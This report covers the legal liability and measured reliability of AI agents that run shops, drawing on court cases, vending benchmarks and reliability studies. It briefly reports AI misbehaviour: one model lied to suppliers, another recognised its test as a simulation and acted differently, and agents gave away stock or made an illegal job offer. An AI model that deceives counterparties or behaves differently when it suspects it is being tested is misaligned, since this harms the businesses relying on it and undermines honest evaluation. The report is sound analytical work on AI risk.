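*The Bot Gave Away the Store* instead applies the rules for human agents, under which the outcome depends on what the business led customers to believe its chatbot could do. A customer who reasonably relied on the chatbot could then hold the owner to a discount, even if the owner had privately told the chatbot never to give one. The article describes a business that cancelled an order and refunded the deposit because its AI had invented the discount code. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reports that a car dealer also withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too good.

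In August 2026, a US appeals court hearing a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity treated Perplexity's agent as an extension of the customer using it (JOLT Digest). The court was deciding who had accessed Amazon's computers, not whether the agent's purchases were binding. The ruling left retailers room to bring contract claims (Ballard Spahr, 2026).

### Liability for false statements

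A business can also owe a customer money because its chatbot gave false information. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada then refused a refund because its actual policy excluded claims after travel.

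Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada also said that its contract terms protected it but failed to produce them, so a company that did produce its terms might have done better.

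The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, a distinction that can greatly change how much a business owes. Damages for misrepresentation are meant to put customers where they would have been without the false statement, while damages for breach of contract are meant to give them what the business promised. The two amounts were about the same for Moffatt, but a customer who paid $1,000 for $50,000 of store credit might get back $1,000 for misrepresentation or $50,000 for breach of contract.

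Courts elsewhere have ruled differently on different facts. A California federal court rejected a claim based on a support chatbot's assurances, but The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can You Sue Over Assurances Made by Company's Customer Service AI Chatbot?* (2024) reads the ruling as leaving room for such claims. In May 2026, according to CMS, a German court ruled against a business whose chatbot had made false statements about medical specialist titles. That case concerned unfair competition, so a business can face legal trouble over its chatbot's false statements even if no customer has a contract to enforce.

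CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes a case that the Hangzhou Internet Court in China decided in December 2025. A general-purpose chatbot gave a user wrong information about a university campus, promised him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong, and suggested that he sue. He sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. The court held that an AI system cannot make a binding promise of its own, that this promise did not express the company's will, and that the user could not reasonably rely on it.

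This ruling is unlikely to help a shopkeeper much. The court found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to communicate an intention to pay compensation, but an owner who tells an agent to set prices and accept orders has plainly chosen to make contracts through it.

### Prices that are obviously wrong

If an agent agrees to a disastrous price, the owner's best legal defence is usually unilateral mistake, a doctrine that can release a party who made a mistake if the other party knew about it. In an English case from 1939, sellers quoted a price per pound when they meant a price per piece. The court released them because the buyer could not reasonably have believed that they meant the price they quoted.

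How much the buyer must have known about the seller's mistake for a deal to be undone depends on the country. In Singapore, a contract is void if the buyer knew of a mistake about one of its terms, and deliberately ignoring the obvious counts as knowledge. A court there can also cancel a contract if the buyer didn't know but should have, and also behaved unconscionably. In the United States, the seller may be able to cancel if the buyer had reason to know of the mistake, unless the seller had taken on the risk of it.

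A business cannot use the doctrine to undo a bad decision made on a false assumption. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871, a racehorse trainer bought new oats and said he had thought they were old. The judges held that such a buyer must keep the oats unless their age was part of the deal, even if the seller noticed the misunderstanding. The Stockholm café's order of 3,000 rubber gloves is similar, because the supplier delivered what the agent ordered and did not have to know how many people the café employed.

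The United Nations trade law commission has published a model law for automated systems (UNCITRAL, 2025). Under it, a business is responsible for what its system does, even if the result was unexpected. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action that the business could not reasonably have expected if the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. This would suit AI agents well, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reports that the European Commission was considering whether to integrate the model law into EU rules or rely on recommendations and voluntary contract terms.

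### Trades at 250 times the market rate

The most detailed ruling on software that made a terrible deal is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded with its own software. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the exchange's buy and sell orders. The program stopped receiving market data, and the exchange began to run out of orders.

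B2C2's programmer, Maxime Boonen, had given his software a fallback price for such moments, so that missing data would never stop it. The software offered to sell the cryptocurrency ether at 10 bitcoin each, when the market rate was about 0.04. Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers as people who might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

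The court held by four votes to one that Quoine had no right to reverse the trades. Quoine's terms described completed orders as "irreversible". The court also found no mistake about the price, because both programs had worked as their programmers designed them to. The customers had merely assumed that the exchange would not malfunction, much as the trainer had assumed that the oats were old.

Since no person had agreed to the trades, the court then assessed what B2C2 had known by examining Boonen's knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to exploit that. The court accepted that his main aim was to protect B2C2 from unexpected events.

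Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought it artificial to decide the case by what Boonen had in mind months before the trades. He would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. That was easy to answer, because Boonen himself had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", Mance wrote. He would have let Quoine cancel the trades, since the error was obvious and undoing it would have harmed nobody else.

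The majority's approach is hard to apply to an AI agent. The software in that case was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, so the programmer's intentions explained what it did. Someone who sets up an AI agent to run a shop doesn't decide in advance that it will sell laptops for $100, so their intentions don't explain such a sale in the same way.

In the shop trials the buyers were people who knew what they were being offered, so a court could ask what they had thought. If customers sent agents of their own, a court would face the problem in Quoine again. Suppose a customer's agent bought the $100 laptops overnight. Under the majority's test, a customer who had told the agent to look for pricing errors would probably have to give the laptops up, while one who had asked only for cheap laptops might keep them. Under Mance's test, both would have to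 give them up if any reasonable buyer would have spotted the error.

### Getting the money back

Even an owner with a good legal case may struggle to recover the money. Banks and countries have different rules, but the common forms of payment generally rank as follows, from easiest to hardest to reverse.

| Payment by the business | How to reverse it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Store credit | Cancel the balance in the shop's own records | The customer may have spent it, or may sue |
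| Card payment | Dispute the charge through the card issuer | Disputes are meant for fraud or missing goods, not poor bargains |
| Bank transfer | Ask the bank to recall the money | The recipient may refuse or may have withdrawn it |
| Cryptocurrency | Ask the recipient to return it | No bank or card company can reverse the transfer |

The ranking assumes that the business is the buyer. When it is the seller, a card payment is less attractive, because a dishonest customer can collect the laptops and then dispute the charge. The rules for bank transfers may also change. In *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026), the Uniform Law Commission announced a fast-track review of who bears the losses from fraudulent cheques and wire transfers in the United States.

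Cryptocurrency can sometimes be recovered. Quoine could reverse its trades because the balances were entries in its own records. But the case shows that a business may be able to take money back without having the right to keep it.

Going to court is often too expensive for a small shop. If the shop has a 60% chance of recovering the $4,000 it lost on the laptops, its claim is worth $2,400 on average, less than a $3,000 legal bill. Small-claims procedures are cheaper, though the shop would still have to find the customer. Moffatt won without a lawyer, and the airline had to repay the C$125 in fees.

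### A truck for $1 and $50,000 of credit

Suppose the two customers from the $1 promotion had insisted on their deals, one for a Tesla Cybertruck at $1 and the other for $50,000 of store credit at $1,000. A court would probably refuse to enforce the truck sale, because anyone would know that an office vending machine could not be selling trucks for $1, and the shop could put the customer back where he started by returning the dollar.

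The store credit is more likely to be enforceable, particularly if the customer had really paid $1,000. Shops do sell credit at a discount to attract customers, and the agent had advertised $50 of credit for $1. Someone who bought a single $50 credit could plausibly have thought it was a generous promotion. That would be harder to argue for a customer who wanted a thousand of them, and his messages about recalculating the total suggest that he knew how much he was getting. He also paid with the credit he was buying. A contract normally requires each side to give something, and the shop could argue that it received nothing. The shop would probably win this case too.

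Both predictions are uncertain because it isn't clear that the agent made a mistake in the legal sense. It chose the $1 price on purpose, unlike a seller who mistypes $1,000 as $1, and courts do not normally release businesses from foolish promotions. The owner would have to argue that they themselves were mistaken, because they never expected the agent to set such a price. UNCITRAL's optional article would support that argument. The majority's reasoning in Quoine might not, since the software there had also charged the price it was supposed to charge. A court could also decide that anyone who lets an agent set prices unsupervised accepts the risk that some will be absurd.

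An absurd price mainly helps to prove that the buyer knew about the mistake. How far the price is from normal doesn't alone decide whether the deal can be undone. The credit was worth 50 times what the customer was supposed to pay, while the Quoine trades were at 250 times the market rate. The law therefore protects a business much better from its agent's most absurd deals than from plausible ones. Suppose the laptop shop's agent signs a two-year contract for $12,000 of unwanted goods at an ordinary price. The supplier has no reason to suspect a mistake, so the shop will probably have to pay the full amount, which is twice its $6,000 reserve.

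## Do rare losses shrink as average performance improves?

The law gives a shop little help with a bad deal that looks plausible, so an owner depends mostly on the agent making few such deals. Newer agents clearly earn more on average than the agents of 2025. If their large losses had become rarer at the same pace, an owner could judge the risk of such losses from profit figures, which are much easier to collect than data on rare losses.

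### Fewer losing weeks

There is good evidence of progress in ordinary trading. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks at its office shops largely disappeared during the second phase of Project Vend. By the end of 2025, the best models could run a vending machine at a profit, according to a Japanese summary of an Andon Labs announcement (technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*).

Scores in simulation have also risen quickly. On Vending-Bench 2, a year-long vending machine simulation, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with just under $5,500 on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached just over $8,000 in February 2026, as Futurism reported. By late September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the Andon Labs leaderboard with $15,515. A straight line through the successive record scores rises by $822 a month. Astra's score is still about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that a strong human strategy could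 make, according to an Andon Labs estimate cited by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

Breakdowns, one way an agent can ruin a business, also seem to have become less common. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) found that in the original simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. An agent would misread a delivery schedule or forget an order, and some then fell into long "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered. On the newer version, Andon Labs observes that the top models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year.

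Some rare losses have the same causes as everyday ones, which is a reason to expect both to shrink together. An agent that checks what a metal cube costs before quoting a price earns a little more on most cubes and avoids the one disastrous batch. Petersson estimated in June 2026 that AI could already run a vending machine company, which fits this record.

The weekly profits from Project Vend are weaker evidence about tail losses, though. Anthropic's chart combines all the shop's locations, so a loss at one machine may not show if others made a profit. The onion contract and the illegal job offer both happened in the second phase, but neither would have produced a losing week because people stopped them in time. A person also still handled every purchase. Anthropic concluded that a wide gap remained between "capable" and "completely robust".

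An agent can perform better on average and still be more likely to ruin the business. For example, the shop with a $2 margin and a $3,000 reserve uses an agent that makes a $6,000 mistake once in 30,000 sales. A new model that negotiates better might raise the margin to $2.30 but make that mistake twice as often. Expected profit would rise from $1,800 to $1,900 a month, so an owner who looked only at profit would upgrade, but the shop's chance of surviving the year would fall from 67% to 45%.

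### What an average of five runs can hide

The headline score on Vending-Bench 2 is an average of five runs. An average of $15,515 could come from five similar runs, or from four that each ended with about $19,400 and one that ended with nothing. The difference would matter a lot to someone with a year's savings in a single shop.

The leaderboard's plus-or-minus figures help to tell these cases apart. Such a figure could be a standard deviation, which measures how much the runs differ from each other, or a standard error, which measures how uncertain the average is. If it is a standard error, the lowest of n runs cannot be further below the average than

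(n − 1) × standard error

and if it is a standard deviation, the limit is tighter. Andon Labs gives the number of runs as five on the leaderboard and six in a September post. Six allows for a worse minimum, so the table uses six.

| Model | Average balance | Plus or minus | Lowest possible run if this is a standard deviation | Lowest possible run if this is a standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
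| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | $1,367 | About $5,200 | About $1,200 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $2,094 | About $6,900 | About $700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $1,074 | About $13,300 | About $10,100 |

On either reading, Astra's worst simulated year was better than an average year for Claude Opus 4.6, the record holder in February. This is strong evidence that ordinary bad years have improved along with the average. Claude Opus 5 also earned more than Opus 4.6 on average, by 39%, but its results varied more, so its worst year may have been no better.

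Six runs provide very little evidence about rare disasters. If one year in ten ended in ruin, a model would still have about a 53% chance of avoiding ruin in all six simulated years. The simulation also puts the agent under less pressure than the office trials did. Its suppliers may quote unreasonable prices or change the terms of a deal, and unhappy customers demand refunds, but journalists in the newsroom could press the agent for hours.

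Newer models do not always score higher, either. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235 in Andon Labs' September tests, about $1,900 less than Opus 5. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7, partly because it performed poorly against adversarial agents. An owner whose software automatically switches to the latest model could therefore end up with an agent that is easier to cheat.

Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that the model identified its environment as a simulation and recalled details of the paper describing it. It treated a supplier's closure as a possible trap and customer complaints as test questions. It also bargained weakly and placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts. These reasons for its low rank complicate any simple link between profits and tail losses.

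That caution lowered its profit, but in a real shop small orders would also limit what any one mistake could cost. For an owner with a small reserve, the model in twelfth place might be a safer choice than some ranked above it. GPT-6 Sol, by contrast, made 50% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. Those lies create a legal risk that its year-end bank balance does not reflect.

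### Steady losses in larger businesses

Andon Labs gave agents harder businesses to run in April 2026. Andon Market had a budget of $100,000, and the Stockholm café had about $21,000. The café's early sales came to about $5,700. Technews reported that both businesses were still losing money in mid-September, with high rents and staff wages as the main difficulties. Andon Labs sees clear improvement with each better model and expects both businesses to become profitable eventually.

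These losses are steady, because rent, wages and the fees for running the AI model fall due every month whatever the agent decides, and the owner can forecast them. Neither business is known to have suffered a sudden loss on the scale of the $1 promotion at the vending machines. That is mildly encouraging, but staff approve significant purchases at Andon Market, so nobody can tell from its accounts whether the agent alone would have avoided such a loss.

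A steady loss also runs down a business's reserve, so a sudden loss becomes more likely to close it even if the agent stays equally reliable. Suppose the café started with $21,000 and lost $1,500 a month. A $10,000 mistake on the first day would leave it with $11,000. After eight months it would have only $9,000, and the same mistake would close it.

Andon Labs opened its Pion platform to others while both businesses were running at a loss. It says it wants to study agents in many more trades than it could manage alone. The company accepts that large numbers of unattended businesses would increase the risk of accidents, and argues that strong automatic monitoring must be in place first.

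Pion has since produced some of the first public results from agents running real businesses without human help. In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each started five online businesses on 30 November. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a way to take payments. The agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers and had to offer easy refunds.

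All fifteen businesses lost money. The figures below come from the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Average loss | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 | $254 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 | $503 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 | $311 | 1 |

Astra had the highest average profit even though it sold nothing and lost money. Faisal reports that it spent only $65 per business on advertising, which accounts for most of its loss. An agent that did nothing would have beaten every agent in the ranking, so ranking agents by average profit over a few days mainly rewards inactivity.

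The averages are also a poor guide to the worst result. Astra's average loss was about a third of Gemini's, but its worst business lost almost as much as Gemini's businesses did on average. Fable made nearly all the sales but also had the largest single loss, on a business that sold funeral programmes, though it lost only half the starting money.

None of this is good evidence that the agents could safely be given a debit card. Together the businesses ran for about 48 days and made 12 sales. Even at the worst rate estimated for the office vending machines, one tail loss in 700 sales, 12 sales would have a 98% chance of including no tail loss. Few people had found these shops yet, so presumably few fraudsters had either.

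### Right once and right every time

Most tests of AI agents report how often an agent succeeds on a single try. A shopkeeper has to get the same kind of task right again and again. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k tries at the same task. If the chance of success on each try is p and the tries are independent,

pass^k = p^k

An agent that handles a refund correctly 98% of the time has an 82% chance (0.98^10) of getting ten in a row right and a 13% chance of getting a hundred in a row right. Pass@k, the chance of succeeding at least once in k tries, makes the same agent look better, since it is practically 100% for ten tries.

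The formula assumes that failures occur at random. An average of 98% could also come from an agent that always succeeds on 98 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other two. Its average pass^10 would still be 98%. This agent could need much less supervision than one with the same average that fails at random, because the owner could find the two tasks and give them to somebody else.

*Humanity's First Exam*, a paper by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants.

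The questions probably make models look less reliable than they are in everyday use, because the researchers built them from examples that at least one model had already got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters more to an agent that counts stock through a camera than to one that reads emails. The test also used single questions and no tools, so it cannot show how an agent would handle a bank account. But it does show that a model can score close to 100% on one try and still have frequent lapses on simple tasks.

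### The Princeton reliability study

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to find out whether reliability improves with average performance. The Princeton University team presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 tasks from GAIA that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can issue refunds or change bookings. The team used only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had checked for errors.

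Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made some of the agent's tools fail. They then calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency covers whether the agent gets the same result each time, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing.
- Robustness covers how well it copes with faults, changed formats and reworded requests.
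- Predictability covers whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm that does.

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its tries at a task, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Four successes in five tries score 0.36. Five successes or five failures score 1, so an agent that gave away the stock every time would count as perfectly consistent. The team has corrected an earlier version of the formula, which scored any mixed result as zero and made the agents look less consistent than they were.

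The main finding is that accuracy rose a lot over 24 months of releases while overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The update in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers models released after January 2026, shows the same pattern. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. GPT-6 Astra and the other models released since then could be more reliable.

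Part of the gap comes from how reliability is scored. Most agents already scored close to the maximum for handling faults and changed formats, so they had little room to improve. Weak agents can also score well on consistency by failing consistently. On Princeton's tracker, the least accurate agent completed 17% of its tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency, while the most accurate completed 80% and scored 0.85. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy is therefore more certain than any estimate of how far it lags.

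Some of the separate metrics are more useful to a shop owner than the overall score. For example, many models still gave different results when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. A customer might therefore get a worse answer just because of how they phrased a request, and a dishonest customer could keep rephrasing one until it worked.

Agents are also poor at recognising which of their own tasks have gone wrong. Princeton researchers paired each of an agent's successes with each of its failures and counted how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Guessing would give 50%. The most accurate agent scored 54%, and the highest score among the 15 agents was 75%. An owner who reviewed only the decisions in which the agent reported low confidence would miss many of the bad ones.

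Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because they regard serious violations as a "tail phenomenon". An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could otherwise get an excellent average score. They also did not test agents against deliberate attacks. One of their safety rules required the agent to resist customers who tried to get around company policy, but nobody searched persistently for a weakness, as a fraudster would.

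A test on real office work also found a gap between benchmark scores and dependable results. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best performers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

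Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two models with almost the same benchmark average can therefore differ a great deal at work, and neither of these was ready to work unchecked. However, the tasks involved no spending, and the percentage of criteria met does not show whether a model made a clumsy chart or reported a false headline figure.

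### Ord's half-life model

A business involves long chains of decisions, and small differences in reliability add up along the way. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of this in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the length of the task is the time a skilled person would need for it. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. If the rate is λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

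S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is the same curve as the shop's chance of surviving a given number of sales. Every agent then has a half-life of ln 2 / λ, or about 0.69 / λ, which is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

Suppose an agent's half-life is eight hours, so it completes half of all eight-hour tasks and a quarter of 16-hour tasks. Tasks can be no longer than about two hours and 35 minutes for it to succeed 80% of the time, and no longer than seven minutes, a 69th of the half-life, for it to succeed 99% of the time. An agent can therefore complete a full day's work impressively often and still be dependable only on very short tasks.

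In this model, failures become rarer as average performance improves, because doubling the half-life halves the hazard rate. But raising the success rate on eight-hour tasks from 50% to 99% takes six doublings, or three years if the half-life doubles every six months. Reaching one failure in 234,000, the rate at which the shop with the $3,000 reserve has a 95% chance of lasting a year, would take about 17 doublings. This comparison overstates the reliability needed in one respect, because most failed tasks cost a shop very little.

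Ord used data on software and research tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and warned that the constant-hazard model might not fit other kinds of work. He also noted that people's success rates in the same data seemed to fall more slowly on long tasks, possibly because people are better at correcting their own mistakes. An agent running a shop can correct a wrong price the next morning, so early errors need not spoil the whole year, but it cannot take back a cryptocurrency payment. A constant hazard rate therefore probably describes irreversible losses better than everyday errors.

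Petersson's 2025 paper offers some support for the model. It found no clear link between the agents' breakdowns and when their context windows filled up. If lost memory were the main cause, breakdowns should have clustered after that point. But the hazard rate may not stay constant in a real shop, because the agent may attract more fraudsters as it gains control of more money.

### How often and how much

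Princeton's safety results allow a rough comparison of how often agents break rules and how much harm the violations do. On its tracker, the five least accurate agents broke at least one rule in 15% of tasks on average, while the five most accurate did so in 3%.

The severity of the violations changed much less. Princeton counts a minor violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. The average was 0.46 for the five least accurate agents and 0.39 for the five most accurate, a fall of about 15%. Individual agents showed no clear pattern. One that completed 79% of its tasks had an average severity of 0.53, while another that completed 28% had an average of 0.27. These averages are unreliable for the best agents because they committed so few violations and because a language model graded the severity.

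If tail losses also became five times rarer, going from one failure in 10,000 sales to one in 50,000, the chance that the shop with the $3,000 reserve lasts a year would rise from 30% to 79%. But the most common violations in the Princeton tests were wrong charges and refunds, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Nobody has published figures that show whether frauds and giveaways on the scale of the $1 promotion have become rarer at the same rate, or at all.

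The severity scale also counts a serious violation as 1 whether it costs $500 or $500,000, so the average would not change if the worst mistakes became more expensive. In the real shops, the cost of the worst mistakes has depended heavily on how much money the agent could reach, and that amount has grown fast. Anthropic's office shop started with about $1,000 in March 2025, and Andon Market had $100,000 thirteen months later. If a single mistake could take the whole budget, failures would have to become a hundred times rarer to keep the expected loss in dollars the same.

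## What failure rate would be acceptable, and how could it be shown?

An owner cannot assume that newer models rarely make ruinous mistakes. Before leaving an agent unsupervised, the owner has to decide how rare a tail loss needs to be and then find out whether the agent meets that standard. Reasonable people could choose standards that differ by a factor of almost 80, and checking even the most lenient one in a single shop takes months.

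### Four standards for the same shop

The shop with the $2 margin makes 1,000 sales a month and keeps a $3,000 reserve, and each failure costs it $6,000. The most lenient standard requires only that the agent break even, which allows one failure in 3,000 sales. An investor with hundreds of shops and a shared reserve might start with this standard. But it leaves no profit, doesn't account for the risk of ruin, and gives no protection if the shops all fail together.

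Somebody with all their savings in one shop would care more about staying open. For a 95% chance of lasting a year, the agent can fail no more than once in 234,000 sales on average, because the reserve cannot cover even one loss. The choice of 95% and one year is a matter of preference, and a shop with a 95% chance of surviving each year has only a 60% chance of lasting ten. This standard also leaves out losses to anyone but the owner. If a limited company with $3,000 in the bank loses $6,000, its suppliers or customers may have to bear the other $3,000.

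An owner who would otherwise hire a manager might ask only that the agent do no worse than a person. This is close to Anthropic's 2025 argument that an AI only has to compete with people at a lower cost. This standard is natural for an employer, but it is hard to turn into a number, and it leaves out what happens when thousands of shops use the same agent.

A lender or landlord might instead ask whether the shop can insure itself against the agent's failures for a premium it can afford. Suppose the owner can spare $200 a month, a tenth of the margin, and an insurer charges twice the expected payout. Expected losses must then stay below $100 a month, or 10 cents a sale, which allows one failure in 60,000 sales. An insurer that knew little about the agent might charge four times the expected payout, so the agent would have to fail half as often to get the same premium. Whether a shop meets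 this standard therefore depends partly on how much evidence the insurer has. The standard also leaves out any loss that the policy excludes.

A larger reserve can change which standard is stricter. With $6,000 in the bank, the shop has a 95% chance of lasting the year if the agent fails once in 23,000 sales. The insurer needs a lower failure rate, one in 60,000.

### What human managers lose

There is a good case for holding an AI agent to the human standard, because people also make expensive mistakes. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of robotic surgery. Human surgeons have a fairly high failure rate, so even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk to patients.

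The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners collects cases in which people use their jobs to steal from their employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. The median loss was $104,000, but the average was $1,457,000, fourteen times as much, because a fifth of the cases cost $1 million or more. Organisations with fewer than 100 employees had the highest median loss of any size group, at $126,000.

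Fraud examiners estimate that organisations lose 5% of their revenue to fraud each year. If the imaginary shop makes 12,000 sales a year at $10 each, its revenue is $120,000, and 5% of that is $6,000, the cost of one tail loss. By this measure, an agent that failed once in 12,000 sales would cost the shop the same share of its revenue as a typical organisation loses to fraud.

That figure is only a rough guide. The 5% is the opinion of fraud investigators, who may overestimate how common fraud is. Also, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), 82.3% of the 36.2 million small businesses in the US have no employees, and so no staff who could steal from them. But the ACFE cases do not include honest mistakes, such as a bad lease or a misread price, so human management costs more than the fraud figures alone suggest.

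Founder Reports' *Business Failure Statistics* puts the first-year closure rate at 22.1% for US businesses that opened in March 2024, and at 21% to 24% for other recent years. About half of new firms last five years and a third last ten, according to Sherwood News (2025). Survival also varies by industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that 43.6% of manufacturers that opened in 2013 were still operating in 2023, compared with 32.1% of wholesalers.

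A shop with an AI manager can close because of a tail loss or for the usual reasons, such as high rent or too few customers, which close 22% of shops in a year. If the agent failed once in about 48,000 sales, tail losses alone would also close 22%, and the two risks together would close 39%. The agent would therefore not be as good as a person. If tail losses closed only 5% of shops, the total would be 26%.

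Many businesses close without a disaster, because the owner retires or finds better work. Founder Reports counts roughly 1.2 million closures of US business premises in 2024, but only 25,960 business bankruptcy filings in the year to March 2026. Some insolvent owners close without filing, so the share of businesses that are ruined is higher than these figures imply, but it is probably well below the closure rate.

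The agent's lower cost also affects the risk. Suppose a part-time manager would cost the shop $1,000 a month more than the agent. An owner who puts the savings into the reserve will have $6,000 in three months, and from then on a single failure will not close the shop. So an agent that makes more large mistakes than a person could still be the safer choice. The first three months are the most dangerous because the reserve is still too small, and an agent that fails once in 10,000 sales has a 26% chance of failing in that time.

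### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Human supervision does not rule out rare large losses. The American trading firm Knight Capital suffered one on 1 August 2012. The US financial regulator, the SEC (2013), traced the loss to the software that sent the firm's orders to stock exchanges. The software contained an old function that nobody was meant to use and that a change in 2005 had broken. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly, which reactivated the function.

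When the market opened, Knight's software could not recognise when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over four million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers. Knight ended up with several billion dollars of unwanted shares and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

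Knight was a regulated firm with managers, risk controls and staff on duty. Starting before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that referred to the error, and nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts. It also had no check that compared orders leaving the software with orders coming in.

A standard that allowed no tail losses would disqualify firms like Knight. Knight's loss is partly a warning about automation, because software placed the orders faster than its supervisors reacted. But it belongs mainly in the record of human failures, since people installed the code without testing it adequately and let it trade without an effective limit on the firm's total exposure.

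### Why people and agents are hard to compare

An employer can dismiss or sue a dishonest manager, and that threat deters others. In the ACFE cases, employers dismissed 68% of the perpetrators. Victims referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals led to a conviction. A manager tempted to steal $6,000 has a job and a clean record to lose, but an agent has neither. The owner can switch to a different agent, but switching doesn't recover the money or deter the next agent.

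Deterrence has limits, since it did not prevent any of those 2,402 frauds. Agents also have some advantages over employees, because they have no debts to pay off and no obvious use for stolen money. In ACFE's data, people with over ten years at their employer caused a median loss of $200,000, four times that of people in their first year, probably because they had more authority and knew the controls better. An owner can keep an agent's powers narrow however long it has been running the business.

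It may be harder to find out what an agent has done wrong, because a shop with no staff has fewer people who might notice something odd and mention it. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in ACFE's study, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Colleagues also helped stop the onion contract and the illegal job offer at Anthropic's office shop.

The most important difference is that human errors are less alike than agents' errors. A story that fools one human manager may not fool the next, but agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons, as Anthropic warned in 2025. This matters little to the owner of one shop, who can reasonably accept an agent that fails as often as a human would. It matters much more to an insurer, bank or wholesaler that deals with a thousand such shops, because all of them could have losses in the same week.

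### Why a shop needs less than an airliner

Aviation has a much stricter standard. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, sets stricter limits for worse failures. The limit for catastrophic failures, which normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, is about one per billion flight hours. For hazardous failures, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, the limit is about one per ten million hours, and for major failures, which may cause injuries, it is about one per 100,000 hours.

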